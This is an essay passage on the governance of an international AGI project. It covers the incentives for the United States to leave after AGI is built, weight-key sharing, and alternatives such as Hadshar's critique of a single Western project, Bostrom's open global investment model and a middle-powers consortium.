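A bargain generous enough to make the United States join may not keep it in after AGI is built. Suppose that before AGI it values membership at 60 and going alone at 50, so it joins. Once the laboratory builds AGI, membership is worth 200. But if the United States could take a copy of the model and run it on its own chips, going alone might be worth 300. It would then leave unless the other members offered it another 100, despite the votes they had already given it. If those votes had also given it control over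 the data centres, leaving would be easier.

A Forethought note describes an extreme form of this problem. If AGI rapidly led to superintelligence, the first project to build it might become a de facto world government. It might automate most of the economy, raise its own army and stop anyone else from building a similar system. Forethought calls this scenario speculative, and it depends on very fast progress that relies little on anyone outside the project. If progress is slower, the United States will still need foreign chips and customers, and will lose more by breaking the treaty.

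Early concessions of influence may persuade the leading state to join, but they do not guarantee that it will stay or obey the treaty after AGI arrives. This weakens the argument that a workable monopoly requires them. Dividing the keys to the weights and spreading the chips among members would do more, because it would reduce what the leading state could gain by leaving. It would also make joining less valuable to that state, so it might require larger concessions at the start. If a state with a majority refuses both safeguards, the other members have little reason to believe its promises.

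### Accepting a majority or avoiding the monopoly

MacAskill accepts an American majority because the realistic alternative may be an American project with no foreign partners. In the draft that Forethought published, he attributes most of the gains from an international project to the monopoly, whether or not the law establishes it, and to limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. On this view, an unequal partnership is worth having if the partners can still stop the worst abuses.

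The 2026 note on world government makes a related case for a coalition of democracies. It argues that moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a gain of eight powers of ten, while including everyone else adds far less. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. These points favour a coalition over a dictatorship, but they favour an American majority much less, because citizens of the other members would have little say over decisions that the United States could make alone. Measuring representation in powers of ten also makes the exclusion of several billion people look minor.

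Rose Hadshar and co-authors are more doubtful about the monopoly itself. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), they argue that combining the Western projects would probably be harmful because it would concentrate power, though they stress their uncertainty. A single project would have no rival with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct, and no competitor to make it sell its best models. It could promise to respect checks and balances, but Hadshar and co-authors ask what would stop it from ignoring them once it was powerful enough.

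This judgement concerns a Western project competing with China, so it does not fully apply to a global one. Part of the case against centralization is that China might respond by speeding up, which would matter less if China belonged to the project. Control by several governments would also make the laboratory less dependent on one president. But a global monopoly would remove every outside competitor, including the Chinese ones, so the concern about whether misconduct would be exposed would be stronger.

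Hadshar and co-authors also suggest that a central project could do only the first, most expensive stage of training and the safety tests, then let private companies adapt the models and sell access to them. If there were several developers instead, they suggest that a regulator could require the leader to sell the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Either measure would leave users with more than one supplier. But selling weights would give more people a chance to misuse or steal them, so it would suit only models that the safety tests had shown to be fairly harmless.

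*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI development to one or more companies with shareholders from around the world. Governments would set rules for responsible development, the companies would strengthen their own governance, and investors would have better protection against expropriation. The companies would most likely be in the United States, according to the summary *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*. Foreign shareholders would receive part of the profits, while the American government would remain the main regulator.

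This proposal avoids the need to persuade the United States to share control of a laboratory, and it uses property rights that courts already enforce. But foreign shareholders would depend on American courts and tax laws, and the temptation to seize their shares would grow with the companies' value. Dividends would also do little to help a country stop the release of a dangerous model. Bostrom presents the proposal as an option to compare with others and says he does not hold it with great conviction.

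Abecassis and colleagues propose instead that middle powers build advanced AI together, without the United States or China. They count five planned European data centres with more than 100,000 specialized chips each, and expect a leading training run to cost about $6.6 billion in 2028. They also report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the available talent because it includes people who have built careers at American companies and may not want to leave.

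The project would still depend on the United States for chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge. Washington could therefore slow it down without being a member. The project would also have its own largest contributors and its own director. Abecassis and colleagues say little about how to restrain them beyond combining member oversight with freedom for the leadership to run the project, but they do argue that members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold the technology from others.

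Until a joint monopoly existed, a laboratory of this kind would add another competitor to the race. But it would give its members an alternative if the United States later proposed such a monopoly. Because they could already build a reasonably good model themselves, they could refuse 15 per cent of the equity and ask for more. They would need to secure enough chips first, because the United States would have an obvious reason to stop selling chips to them.
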